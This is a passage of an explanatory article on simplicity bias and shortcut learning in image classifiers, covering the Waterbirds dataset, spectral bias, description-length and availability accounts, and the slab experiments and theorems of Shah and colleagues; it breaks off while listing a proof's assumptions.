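# Simplicity bias in deep networks and the neglect of task-relevant objects

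## How a classifier can score well without using the object

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks, after ordinary training, to rely on simple properties of their input even when more complex properties predict the right answer as well or better. For example, a network that labels cows correctly on grassland may fail on a cow on a beach, which suggests that its answers depended on the grass. Simplicity bias is the usual explanation for such failures in image recognition. Researchers have documented the failures many times, but the explanation is less certain because it has several steps, and evidence for one step does not establish the others.

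### Classifiers, losses and features

An image classifier assigns an image one label from a fixed list. The image is a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, so a colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 numbers. A neural network passes these through many layers of simple arithmetic and ends with a score for each label. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and training is the search for good values.

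The search needs a measure of error, the loss. Take a task with two labels, written y = +1 and y = −1, and a network whose output f(x) for an image x is positive when its answer is +1 and negative when its answer is −1. The usual loss for one image, known as log-loss or cross-entropy, is

log(1 + exp(−y·f(x))).

An output of 0, which favours neither label, gives a loss of 0.69. An output of size 3 gives a loss of 0.05 if its sign is right and 3.05 if its sign is wrong. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the average loss over a batch of training images, then makes all those changes at once. "Standard training" means gradient descent on the average training loss, with no added term or data about which part of the image matters. As the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out, a network being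 trained to separate waterbirds from landbirds receives images and labels, but no information about what defines either kind of bird.

Most image networks follow one of two designs. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so that the same pattern detector works at every position, and combines the results into detectors for larger patterns. ResNet-50, which appears in many of the experiments on this subject, is a convolutional network. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, and processes them much as a language model processes words, with every patch able to draw on information from every other. A transformer has few of the assumptions about images that are built into convolution, such as that nearby pixels are related, so it needs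 more training data.

A feature is any property of the input that helps to predict the label, such as colour, texture, outline or background. The core feature is the one that defines the task, usually the object itself. The foreground is the pixels that the object covers, and the background is everything else. Which feature is core depends on the task, not the image. If the task were to sort bird photographs by habitat, the core feature would be the water rather than the plumage.

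Developers normally test a classifier on images held back from training. If they split the collection at random, both sets follow the same statistics, and statisticians call the test set i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed"). Any accidental link between label and background is then as strong in the test set as in the training set, so relying on it does not lower a network's score. An out-of-distribution test set differs systematically from the training set, for example by breaking that link.

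In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. At least three rules fit the training images (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no i.i.d. test can distinguish them. The network had no convolutions, and the researchers note that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from relying on position in this way.

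### Waterbirds

Much of the research on backgrounds uses one dataset, Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto water scenes (ocean or lake) and land scenes (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. They put 95% of each kind on the matching background in the training set, but split each kind evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set.

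| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 2,255 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2,255 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 642 | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 642 | 100% |

A rule that uses only the background, answering "waterbird" when there is water and "landbird" otherwise, is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%). On the test set its accuracy is 50%, compared with 78% for answering "landbird" every time.

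Average accuracy doesn't show this reliance on the background, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of label and background. The background-only rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

Real networks do better than a rule that uses only the background. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on other photographs and trained it in the standard way on Waterbirds. It classified every training image correctly and reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test set, with 60.0% in the worst group. The average makes the network look better than it is, because they weighted each group by its share of the training set, and the background-only rule would score 95.0% under that weighting. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) instead report unweighted test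 accuracy, which for their ResNet-50 was 93.6% overall and 74.9% in the worst group.

So the bird does contribute to the answers, though less than it should. It seems to contribute late. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was already 93.8% while worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background alone would give. (Some of that low figure may reflect the shortage of waterbirds in the training set, which favours the answer "landbird" whatever the scene.)

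*AIM* (2025) describes a harder version of the dataset without the 240 exceptional images. In this version, every training waterbird is on water and every landbird is on land, so nothing in the data indicates whether the task is to classify the bird or the background. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the exceptions, the worst-group accuracy of standard training dropped from 74.9% to 33.4%.

Waterbirds do live near water, but the Waterbirds dataset sets the strength of the correlation between bird and background artificially. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such correlations world-induced and distinguishes them from sampling-induced ones, which come from how the data was gathered, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. Collecting more images in the same way removes neither kind. *SpurLens* (2025), which tests multimodal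 language models that were not trained on the dataset, points out that a model may err on the pasted images because they look odd rather than because the background misleads it.

### Shortcuts, overfitting and wrong labels

Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world ones. Shortcut learning is training that produces such a rule. "Shortcut" can also mean the feature that the rule uses, which is the more convenient sense. A shortcut is then a feature that predicts the label in the training data, is not what the task is about, and fails when the correlation breaks.

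Shortcut learning differs from overfitting. An overfitted rule works on the training images but fails on an i.i.d. test set because it depends on peculiarities of individual images. A shortcut works on the i.i.d. test set and fails only out of distribution, while the intended solution works on both. An ordinary held-out test therefore detects overfitting but not shortcuts, so a classifier that relies on a shortcut can still be put into use.

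A network can rely on a shortcut for most examples and memorise the exceptions. The ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues correctly classified all 56 training images of waterbirds on land, which no background-only rule could do, yet did far worse on new images from its weakest group. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, reproduced this pattern in a model simple enough to analyse. Each of their 1,000 training examples had 300 numbers: one that always matched the label, one that matched it 90% of the time but was ten times larger, and 298 of pure noise. A linear model, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, classified every training example correctly. On new examples, it scored about 90% where the large, unreliable number agreed with the label and about 30% where it disagreed. The model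 used the shortcut for the majority and fitted the exceptions through the noise.

Wrong labels can make a network seem to rely on the background when it doesn't. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) found that some landbirds in Waterbirds were labelled as waterbirds because of similar species names, and that some background scenes already contained a bird. A class list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) probably shows the first error. It marks the eastern towhee, the western meadowlark and the western wood pewee as water species, but the green-tailed towhee as a land species. All three misplaced names contain the letters "tern", and terns are on the original list of waterbirds. If a mislabelled meadowlark appears in front of a forest, a network that recognises the bird correctly will answer "landbird" and be marked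 wrong in the group of waterbirds on land, just as if it had relied on the background.

After correcting both problems, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% for standard training, compared with the 60% that Sagawa's team had published. The labels may not account for all of the difference, since the two figures come from different groups' training runs. Roder and Schweighofer reached 74.9% on a training set with the original group sizes. The 60% figure probably overstates how much standard training on this dataset neglects the bird, though by an unknown amount.

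### The argument from simplicity

Label errors aside, the bird in Waterbirds settles the label. Puli and colleagues draw the consequence that the best possible predictor, even for the training data, uses the bird alone, and that standard training could in principle arrive at it. The usual account of why it does not has four steps:

1. Several features of the training images predict the label.
2. One of them is simpler than the object.
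3. Standard training learns the simplest predictive feature first, and the error that remains gives little pressure to learn the rest.
4. Therefore the network neglects the object, and fails when the simple feature misleads.

*Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) attributes shortcut learning to simple features such as colour, texture and background, which networks learn before harder evidence. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) likewise holds that networks learn shortcuts because these reduce training error, and favour them because they are simple.

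Each step can fail independently. The first step, that the background predicts the label, holds in Waterbirds because its creators designed the dataset that way. In a collection of ordinary photographs, the background may predict the label well, poorly or not at all, and the only way to find out is to measure it.

An explanation based on simplicity needs a definition of "simpler" other than "whatever the network ended up using". It also has to show why simplicity would outweigh lower predictivity, which is how often a feature used alone gives the right training label. In Waterbirds, predictivity is 95% for the background and close to 100% for the bird. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore separate predictivity from availability, the ease with which a network can extract a feature, and show on synthetic data that high availability can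 override lower predictivity. But *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* cites cases in which networks used a shortcut that was no easier to learn than the core feature.

The third step is partly right, but it is incomplete. A network that favours neither label starts at an average loss of 0.69, and the best rule that reads only the background lowers the Waterbirds training loss to about 0.17. In a model that adds a score for the bird to a score for the background, the gradient towards using the bird is then less than a fifth of what it was at the start. It will not vanish until the network also fits the 240 exceptions, which account for nearly three quarters of the remaining loss. According to *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024), the network memorises these exceptions, which drives its training loss to zero and stops learning before it reaches more meaningful patterns.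 The linear model of Puli and colleagues points to another mechanism. They trained it until its loss was around one billionth, and it still depended more on the shortcut, because gradient descent on this loss tends towards solutions with small weights, and a feature ten times larger needs a smaller weight. If they are right, the conclusion could hold for a network even where the third step gives the wrong cause.

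A network that "neglects the object" may never have learned to detect the bird, or it may detect the bird in its inner layers but give it little weight in the final answer. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) cites earlier work on retraining only the last layer of a network as evidence that what a network represents can differ from what its classifier uses. Two measurements distinguish these cases. Reliance is how much the network's answers change when someone removes, randomises or contradicts a feature. Decodability is how well a simple classifier can read the feature out of the network's internal activity, whether or not the network uses it. Low worst-group accuracy is evidence only about reliance. A network with low reliance on the bird and high decodability may need only a new final layer, whereas one that never learned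 to detect the bird needs different training from the start.

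## What makes a feature simple or easy to use

Researchers commonly measure simplicity by the number of linear pieces in the boundary between the classes, the frequency of the function that the network learns, or the length of the shortest description of the rule. A large plain background is simple by all three measures, but a fine texture is simple by some and not by others. Two of the measures also don't account for how much of the image a feature covers, which affects whether a network uses it.

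### Linear pieces in the boundary

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature's complexity as the smallest number of flat pieces a classifier's boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. Their example is telling white swans from bears. A nearly linear classifier that uses only colour gets everything right except polar bears. A classifier that uses shape could be almost perfect, but its boundary would have to bend many times.

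They built artificial data from single numbers so that the cuts needed to separate the classes could be counted exactly. In a linear block, one class lies between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1, so one cut separates them. In a k-slab block, the classes alternate in k bands along the line, so separating them takes k − 1 cuts. In a noisy linear block, some points fall in a middle zone where the classes mix. With a tenth of the points there, the best possible accuracy falls to 95%, but the block still needs only one cut. A feature's simplicity can therefore vary independently of how well it predicts the class, and the argument from simplicity depends on this.

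The count is hard to apply to photographs because nobody knows how many flat pieces would separate waterbirds from landbirds in a space of 150,528 dimensions. In their image experiments, Shah and colleagues treat handwritten digits as the simple feature and small photographs as the complex one, by analogy with the blocks.

### The frequency of a function

Almost any function can be written as a sum of waves. If the slow waves dominate, the output changes gradually with the input. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018) uses the term spectral bias for the tendency of neural networks to favour such low-frequency functions. During training, this bias appears as learning the slow waves before the fast ones. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to reproduce sin(x) + sin(2x). Early in training its output is close to sin(x), and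 the faster wave appears later.

Images have a frequency of their own, which is easy to confuse with this one. The spatial frequency of an image describes how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A plain grey image has only the lowest spatial frequency, while a sharp edge contains high ones. The frequency of a function describes how quickly the classifier's output changes as the whole image changes. The two can come apart completely:

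- A classifier might measure how strongly an image matches one fixed checkerboard of single pixels. It reads the highest spatial frequency there is, but its output is a weighted sum of the pixels, which is about as smooth as a function can be.
- Another might switch its answer every time the average brightness rises by 1%. It reads only the lowest spatial frequency, but the function has a very high frequency.

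Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to fit the low frequencies of a target function first, however strong or weak those frequencies are. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) traces this bias to the ReLU, a common network unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. High frequencies are weak in functions built from these units, and only a tiny share of the possible parameter settings can represent them.

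Testing this on images is difficult because a full frequency analysis in thousands of dimensions is impossible. Xu and colleagues instead averaged the labels of similar images in two small collections to get a smooth part, and treated what was left as a remainder. In every network they tried, the error on the smooth part fell much faster than the error on the remainder. They also point out that networks generalise badly on the parity function. Its output flips whenever any one of its binary inputs flips, and its spectrum is concentrated at high frequencies.

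Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, added a wave to the training labels of CIFAR-10, a set of 32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and recorded when networks began to reproduce it. The networks fitted low-frequency waves almost immediately but did not fit the highest-frequency ones within 250 passes through the data. During training, the frequency of the learned function rose along paths between images of different classes and fell along paths within a class. An accurate classifier is flat inside each class and steep between classes, so no single frequency describes it well.

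The two kinds of frequency are linked in practice because most of the variation in photographs is at low spatial frequencies. When Fridovich-Keil and colleagues made the added wave depend on one spatial frequency at a time, networks most readily learned functions of the low ones. Lin, Gao and Sang (2022), in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, likewise found that networks use high spatial frequencies much less than low and middle ones. The order of learning depended mainly on how much of the images' content lay at each frequency. Networks may therefore favor low spatial frequencies because they are strong in photographs, rather than because rules that use them are simpler.

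### Description length

The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest computer program that carries it out. No procedure can calculate it in general, so researchers use substitutes.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, used network size. Their images showed a single plain shape on a black background, and in training its colour, scale, shape and orientation each gave the label perfectly. They then tested the networks on images in which the four cues disagreed. Three different designs, including a vision transformer, all relied mainly on colour. Separately, the team looked for the smallest convolutional network that could learn each cue alone with under 1% training error:

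| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

A convolutional network given all four cues used them in the same order as the ranking. When colour was left out, scale took its place.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the match by the number of parameter settings that produce each rule. Earlier theory holds that randomly chosen parameters are exponentially more likely to give a function with a short description, so training should reach such functions more often. To support this explanation, they disturbed the parameters of networks that used shape, scale or orientation, then retrained the networks on images where all the cues agreed. With larger disturbances, the networks increasingly ended up using colour.

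### A background, a texture and a small object

Some idealised images show where the measures part ways.

| Feature | Linear pieces | Function frequency | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large background, blue or green | One | Low | Short |
| Fine stripes against plain grey | More than one | Higher | Short |
| Small patch, blue or green, on grey | One | Higher | Short |
| Small object known by its shape | Many | High | Long |

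Suppose the stripes are one pixel wide and either a light or a dark stripe may come first. A plain grey image is then the exact average of the two striped images. On the straight path from one striped image to the other, the correct label changes from "striped" to "plain" and back. No single flat boundary can therefore separate striped images from plain ones, and the function's output has to change direction along the path. Yet the rule is short: compare each pixel with its neighbour, ignore the sign of the difference, and add up the results. A convolutional network can do this with one small filter and its negative. A network without convolution would have to learn the comparison separately at each position, so its description of the function is longer.

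A function can tell a blue patch from a green one by adding up the blue and subtracting the green. This works for a patch of any size, so the function for a small patch has the same number of pieces and the same description length as the one for a large background. But swapping blue for green changes far fewer pixels in the small patch, so the function has to be steeper to give equally different outputs.

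Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tasks in which fine texture matters more than an object's outline, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They used a transform to split each image into spatial-frequency bands. To find out which bands a trained network used, they removed one band at a time from the test images and measured the drop in accuracy. To find out which bands were useful, they removed bands from both training and test images and trained networks from scratch.

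The networks depended heavily on a few of the lowest spatial-frequency bands. Removing these bands before training raised accuracy on ordinary test images by up to 10%, so the finer bands predicted the label better than the networks' usual mixture. On tissue samples, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 84% to 88%. When the team added artificial fog, which mostly alters low frequencies, removing the low bands raised accuracy by up to 40%. On CIFAR-10, where object shape matters more, the gain on ordinary images was only 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.3%.

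These networks ignored information that would have helped even on an i.i.d. test, so a poor choice of feature can reduce accuracy even when conditions haven't changed. But heavy use of low bands is not always a mistake. For galaxies and satellite images, networks also relied on the low bands, but removing them lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1%, while raising accuracy on corrupted images by 3% to 7%.

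The study is weaker evidence about why the networks used the low bands. Şirin and colleagues describe these bands as shading and camera effects, and attribute their use to a bias towards simple features. But the fine texture can also be described briefly. The low bands also contain most of the variation in an image, and the team rescaled the images after each removal using the mean and spread of the remaining data. This would have increased the amplitude of the fine texture in the network's input, so part of the gain may have come from the rescaling rather than from removing a simpler alternative.

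### How much data a complex feature needs

None of these measures indicates when a complex feature is worth learning. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, address this by putting complexity and predictivity on one scale, measured in bits. They treat learning as a problem of sending the training labels to someone who already has the images. The sender first describes a model p, and then sends each label in a code based on the model's predictions. The total length is

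L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x),

where L(p) is the number of bits that describe the model and the sum runs over the N training examples. A label that the model gave a probability of 0.95 costs 0.07 bits, and one that it gave 0.05 costs 4.3 bits. The best model is the one with the smallest total.

Suppose that a shortcut is wrong on 5% of the labels. With suitably confident predictions, its average cost per label is

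0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.286 bits.

Suppose a complex feature predicts every label perfectly but takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut. The complex feature needs no extra bits per label, while the shortcut needs 0.286, so the complex feature gives the shorter total only when N is greater than 10,000 / 0.286, or about 35,000 examples. If the shortcut were wrong on only 1% of labels, it would need 0.081 bits per label, and the complex feature would give the shorter total only above about 124,000 examples. If the shortcut is never wrong, no amount of data of the same kind makes the complex feature's total shorter.

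The same calculation for Waterbirds shows how little a learner gains by fitting those exceptions. The best rule that uses only the background leaves a loss of about 0.17 per image (0.24 bits), or roughly 1,170 bits over the whole training set. An ideal learner of this kind would use the bird only if describing it took at most 1,170 bits more than describing the background, which is about the information in 146 characters of plain text. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps because a pretrained network already contains much of the description and so needs fewer new examples.

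To test the theory, the researchers estimated L(p) from the speed of learning. The method treats the labels as a message sent one at a time, with each label encoded using a network that has learned from all the earlier ones. The early labels need more bits than they would with the final network, and the total excess is the estimated description length of that network. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. Retraining after every label would take too long, so they retrained at a series of increasing dataset sizes. They estimated each feature's description length on data where the other features were shuffled and therefore useless.

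The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. In one experiment, the digit's shape always gave the right label, and its colour did so 75% of the time. Small networks with two hidden layers relied on colour when they were trained on few examples and on shape when they were trained on many.

Another experiment reversed the roles. Shape predicted the label only 85% of the time, and colour alone did not predict it because colour meant different things in two equally common groups of images. A column of black and white pixels at the edge identified the group, but a network could use it only after memorising 100 arbitrary patterns. Together, the column and the colour predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied on shape at intermediate dataset sizes and switched to the patterns when they had more data. The switch would make them less accurate on new images with different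 patterns. A bias towards simplicity can thus keep a network relying on the core feature when that feature is the simpler one, and more data of the same kind can make a classifier less reliable.

Marty and colleagues varied how predictive and how complex the features were. They found a correlation of 0.976 between the dataset size at which the theory predicted a switch and the size at which networks actually switched. This is a stronger result than matching a ranking, because the theory also predicted how the switching point would change with the features.

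The experiments were limited to small networks and images, because estimating complexity takes many training runs. The theory compares models that each use a separate set of features, so it predicts a sudden switch between features, but the networks switched gradually and used both features in between. Real image classifiers also mix features. Roder and Schweighofer's network did not rely on the background alone, even on Waterbirds without its exceptions, where the background predicts the label perfectly. The complexity estimate also depends on the learner. Anything that lets a network learn a feature from fewer examples, including making the feature larger in the image, would probably shorten the feature's measured description.

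### Availability

Hermann and colleagues separate the size of a feature from the complexity of the rule that uses it. They generate two hidden numbers for each example, a shortcut z_s and a core feature z_c. Within each class, each number follows a bell curve with a spread of 1, centred at +μ for one class and −μ for the other. A larger μ means less overlap between the classes and therefore higher predictivity. They then turn the pair into an input of 100 numbers and vary availability in two ways:

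- **Amplification** multiplies a feature by a constant before adding it to the input. It stands for anything that makes a feature larger or repeats it, such as covering more pixels.
- **Nesting** passes a feature through layers of a random network, so that a classifier has to undo those layers to recover it.

Nesting makes the rule itself more complicated, but amplification doesn't, because the sign of the feature still gives the best guess at the label and one cut is still enough.

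They measure reliance on a grid of 900 test points that covers all combinations of the two features evenly. With the network's answers ŷ written as +1 or −1,

reliance = |average of ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ·sign(z_c)|.

Reliance on the shortcut is scored +1 for a classifier that uses only the shortcut, −1 for one that uses only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses both equally. Some reliance can be correct, because two imperfect features together may predict better than either alone, so shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the statistically optimal classifier. In the main experiments, the two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. With predictivities of 0.85 for the shortcut and 0.90 for the core feature, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut.

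When both features had a predictivity of 0.90, networks relied too much on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was 64 times as large as the core feature, adding layers increased the bias. A network with ReLU units was also more biased than an otherwise identical linear one. When the two features were equally large, networks favoured the less deeply nested one.

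The effect of depth fits an observation in *Deep frequency principle towards understanding why deeper learning is faster* (2020). In a deeper network, low frequencies make up more of the function that remains for the last hidden layer to learn, so deeper networks may have a stronger spectral bias. Nobody has shown that this causes Hermann and colleagues' result, and their networks are quite different from the image classifiers in use.

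Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear models are relatively unbiased seems to conflict with the result of Puli and colleagues, whose linear model depended on a shortcut because the shortcut feature was ten times larger. The training conditions probably explain the difference. Hermann and colleagues minimised squared error. If the data determine a single best linear solution, enlarging a feature shrinks its weight and leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Puli and colleagues used log-loss on data that many different solutions fitted perfectly, so training favoured a solution with small weights, which relied on the larger feature. Availability can therefore bias linear models under some training conditions.

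### A theorem for ReLU networks

Hermann and colleagues also derive the direction of the bias mathematically. They consider a network with one hidden layer, so wide that training it is equivalent to kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. They then examine how much the learned function changes when each feature is rescaled slightly.

For a linear network, the answer is the same for both features. Under their assumptions such a network can learn only one pattern of outputs, up to an overall scale, so rescaling a feature cannot alter the pattern. For a ReLU network with features of availability a₁ and a₂, the difference in sensitivity between feature 1 and feature 2 has the same sign as

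a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂².

The product aμ is half the distance between the two class averages, measured along that feature in the network's input. The network is more sensitive to the feature for which this distance is larger. Greater predictivity increases the distance by raising μ, and greater amplification increases it by raising a, so more of one can make up for less of the other.

For bell curves with a spread of 1, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 has μ = 1.036, and a core feature with a predictivity of 0.90 has μ = 1.282. If both are equally available, the core feature has the larger product of μ and availability, so the network is more sensitive to it. The network becomes more sensitive to the shortcut when the shortcut is more than 1.282 / 1.036, or about 1.24, times as available. At a ratio of 1.1, it is still more sensitive to the core feature, even though the shortcut is more available.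 When the features are equally predictive, the network is more sensitive to whichever is more available.

The ratio of 1.24 marks only a change of direction and does not measure how many answers would change. The two sensitivities first differ at the ninth derivative, so the difference is minute for a small rescaling. Unlike the measure of shortcut bias, the theorem does not compare the network with an optimal classifier, so a network just below 1.24 could still use the shortcut more than it should.

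The derivation relies on several approximations:

- The network has one hidden layer and is extremely wide, so it does not learn new internal features as ordinary networks do.
- It minimises squared error, while most image classifiers minimise log-loss.
- A quadratic formula replaces the exact similarity measure of a ReLU network.
- The spread within each class shrinks towards zero.

The last assumption, that the spread is close to zero, does not fit the worked example well. With so little spread, the classes would not overlap and both features would have a predictivity of 1, not 0.85 and 0.90. Hermann and colleagues checked the theory by simulating the exact ReLU formula with a limited number of examples, and found the same pattern. But their simulations used a spread of 0.01 and class averages at least ten times that far from zero, so they support the quadratic formula without testing classes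 that overlap.

### Patch size and backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues used images to test how an object's size affects a network's reliance on it. They drew a circle and a square at random positions in each image, and the colour of each shape carried one feature. The rule for reading colour was equally simple for both, so the main difference was size. When the features were equally predictive, a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied more on the circle as its area grew to five times the original. When the circle was four times as available as the square, the network was biased towards it even if its colour was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more pixels than objects do, so they may have an advantage unrelated to the simplicity of the rule.

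The team then trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on samples of 1,200 images from Waterbirds, keeping the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varying the background's. If the background is right 95% of the time and the two cues err independently, the odds of being right are 99 to 1 for the bird and 19 to 1 for the background, so the optimal classifier should follow the bird when they disagree. As the background became more predictive, the networks' accuracy on such conflicting images fell steeply, far more than the optimal classifier's.

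Hermann and colleagues conclude that the background is more available than the bird. The comparison broadly supports this, but it assumes a classifier that can already recognise the bird. A network trained from random parameters on 1,200 images will often misidentify the bird, and may then do better by relying on the background. The excess reliance on the background could come from its size, the complexity of the bird's shape, or too few examples to learn that shape.

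When they altered the images, networks classified more conflicting images by the bird if the bird was larger, or if the background had parts missing, was grey instead of coloured, had added noise, or lacked high spatial frequencies. The last result means that the networks were using fine detail in the forests and water as well as broad areas of colour. A Waterbirds background is therefore not the large plain surface on which the measures of simplicity agree.

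The manipulations also affected a ResNet-50 pretrained on ordinary photographs, although the team trained only a new final layer and kept the others fixed. Background availability can therefore influence which features the final layer uses even when training does not change which features the network detects.

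## When the simplest feature drives out the others

A bias towards simple features can mean that a network learns the simple feature before the others, gives it more weight at the end of training, or uses only that feature. Only the third would explain a network that ignores the object completely.

The claim that networks learn simple features early has the most support. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that their networks fitted slow waves in the labels long before fast ones. *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) reports a similar order for photographs described as sums of waves. Networks first learned to use each wave's amplitude (its strength) and only later its phase, which determines where edges fall. But the feature a network learns first need not dominate at the end. In the Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues, the bird seems to have had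 little influence until after the first pass through the data.

### One linear feature among many slabs

Shah and colleagues argue that networks can use the simplest feature exclusively, and they test this with data built from linear and slab blocks. Each example in their main dataset has 50 numbers, any one of which is enough to predict the label perfectly. One number comes from a linear block, where a single cut separates the classes, and the other 49 come from 5-slab blocks, which need four cuts. They also rotate the data at random, so that every input to the network is a mixture of the features.

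To find out which features a trained network uses, they replace a feature's value in each test example with the value from another example picked at random. This randomisation preserves the feature's distribution but breaks its link with the label. If accuracy falls to 50% when they randomise the linear feature, the network depends on that feature. If nothing changes when they randomise all 49 slabs, the network is invariant to the slabs. They compare the network's scores as well as its answers, because the slabs could affect the scores without changing any answers.

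Randomising the linear feature reduced fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks to guessing, while randomising every slab left their answers and the spread of their scores practically unchanged. Even a network with 2,000 hidden units used only the linear feature when there were 249 slabs beside it. But networks could learn the slabs when the team removed the linear feature, and they then classified everything correctly after training on the same number of examples.

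Whether a feature counts as simple depends on the other features in the dataset. Networks ignored 5-slab features when a linear feature was available, but when a dataset had one 5-slab feature and 49 7-slab features, they used only the 5-slab feature.

Earlier training can at least partly prevent a network from relying on the linear feature alone, whereas changing the optimiser, the type of unit, the regularisation or the scale of the starting weights made no difference. A network trained first on slabs alone, and then on data that included the linear feature, began to use the linear feature and relied much less on the slabs, but did not abandon them. When the starting weights were a mixture of slab-trained and random weights, and at least half of the mixture was random, the network ended up using only the linear feature.

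### Digits joined to photographs

Shah and colleagues repeated the test on images with a dataset called MNIST-CIFAR. Each image joins a handwritten digit from MNIST to a small photograph from CIFAR-10. In one class the digit is 0 and the photograph shows an automobile, and in the other the digit is 1 and the photograph shows a truck. The training set has 50,000 of these images.

Four convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, classified the pairs perfectly or almost perfectly. When the team randomised the digits, the networks could barely tell the two classes apart. Randomising the photographs did not affect their performance. A network trained on the photographs alone had reached 95.4% accuracy, so the photographs contained nearly enough information for the whole task. Two other pairings of digits and objects gave the same result. The team also searched for a single small change to the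 pixels that would mislead one of the networks on many images, and 99.3% of that change fell on the digit.

This is good evidence that the networks rely only on the digit, but the task is unusual. The digit predicts the label slightly better than the photograph does, so a network can ignore the photograph without losing accuracy on an ordinary test. The digit is also a bright shape on a black background, so it may be more available as well as simpler. Randomisation also tests only the output, and *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that keeping only the top-ranked components of such networks reveals that they do respond to the photograph.

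### A less predictive feature that still wins

Shah and colleagues built a dataset where the simple feature is less predictive than the complex ones. It combines one noisy linear feature, which can give at most 95% accuracy, with 49 seven-slab features that each predict the label perfectly. They trained six fully connected networks on 40,000 examples and chose the best of 180 combinations of training settings for each network.

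Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and randomising the linear feature reduced it to 50%. Networks of the same sizes reached about 100% when the slabs were the only features. The noisy linear feature therefore lowered accuracy by about five percentage points on an i.i.d. test, where relying on a shortcut usually does no harm.

Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, higher than the linear feature alone allows. The networks had memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning a slab that would have explained them, much as the linear model of Puli and colleagues used noise to fit its exceptions.

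The linear rule's shorter description cannot fully explain this choice, so the way gradient descent searches for a rule must also matter. The linear feature does not help predict the label for a tenth of the examples, so specifying the labels takes about 0.1 more bits each, or 4,000 bits over the training set. A rule based on one slab feature requires a direction in 50 dimensions and six cut points, which is only a few more numbers than the linear rule requires, or under 200 more bits at 32 bits per number. The ideal learner of Marty and colleagues would therefore choose the slab if it measured complexity by the shortest description. Their practical estimate of complexity, which uses the speed of learning, might be much higher for the slab.

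### What the theorems assume

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of their result for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The linear feature equals the label, +1 or −1. The slab feature is 0 for one class and randomly +1 or −1 for the other, and the remaining inputs are noise. After a fixed number of gradient steps, the network makes almost no errors. With d inputs, its weights on the linear feature are roughly √d times as large as its weights on the slab, which have hardly moved from their small random starting values.

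The proof assumes that:

- the starting weights are small and only the first layer learns;
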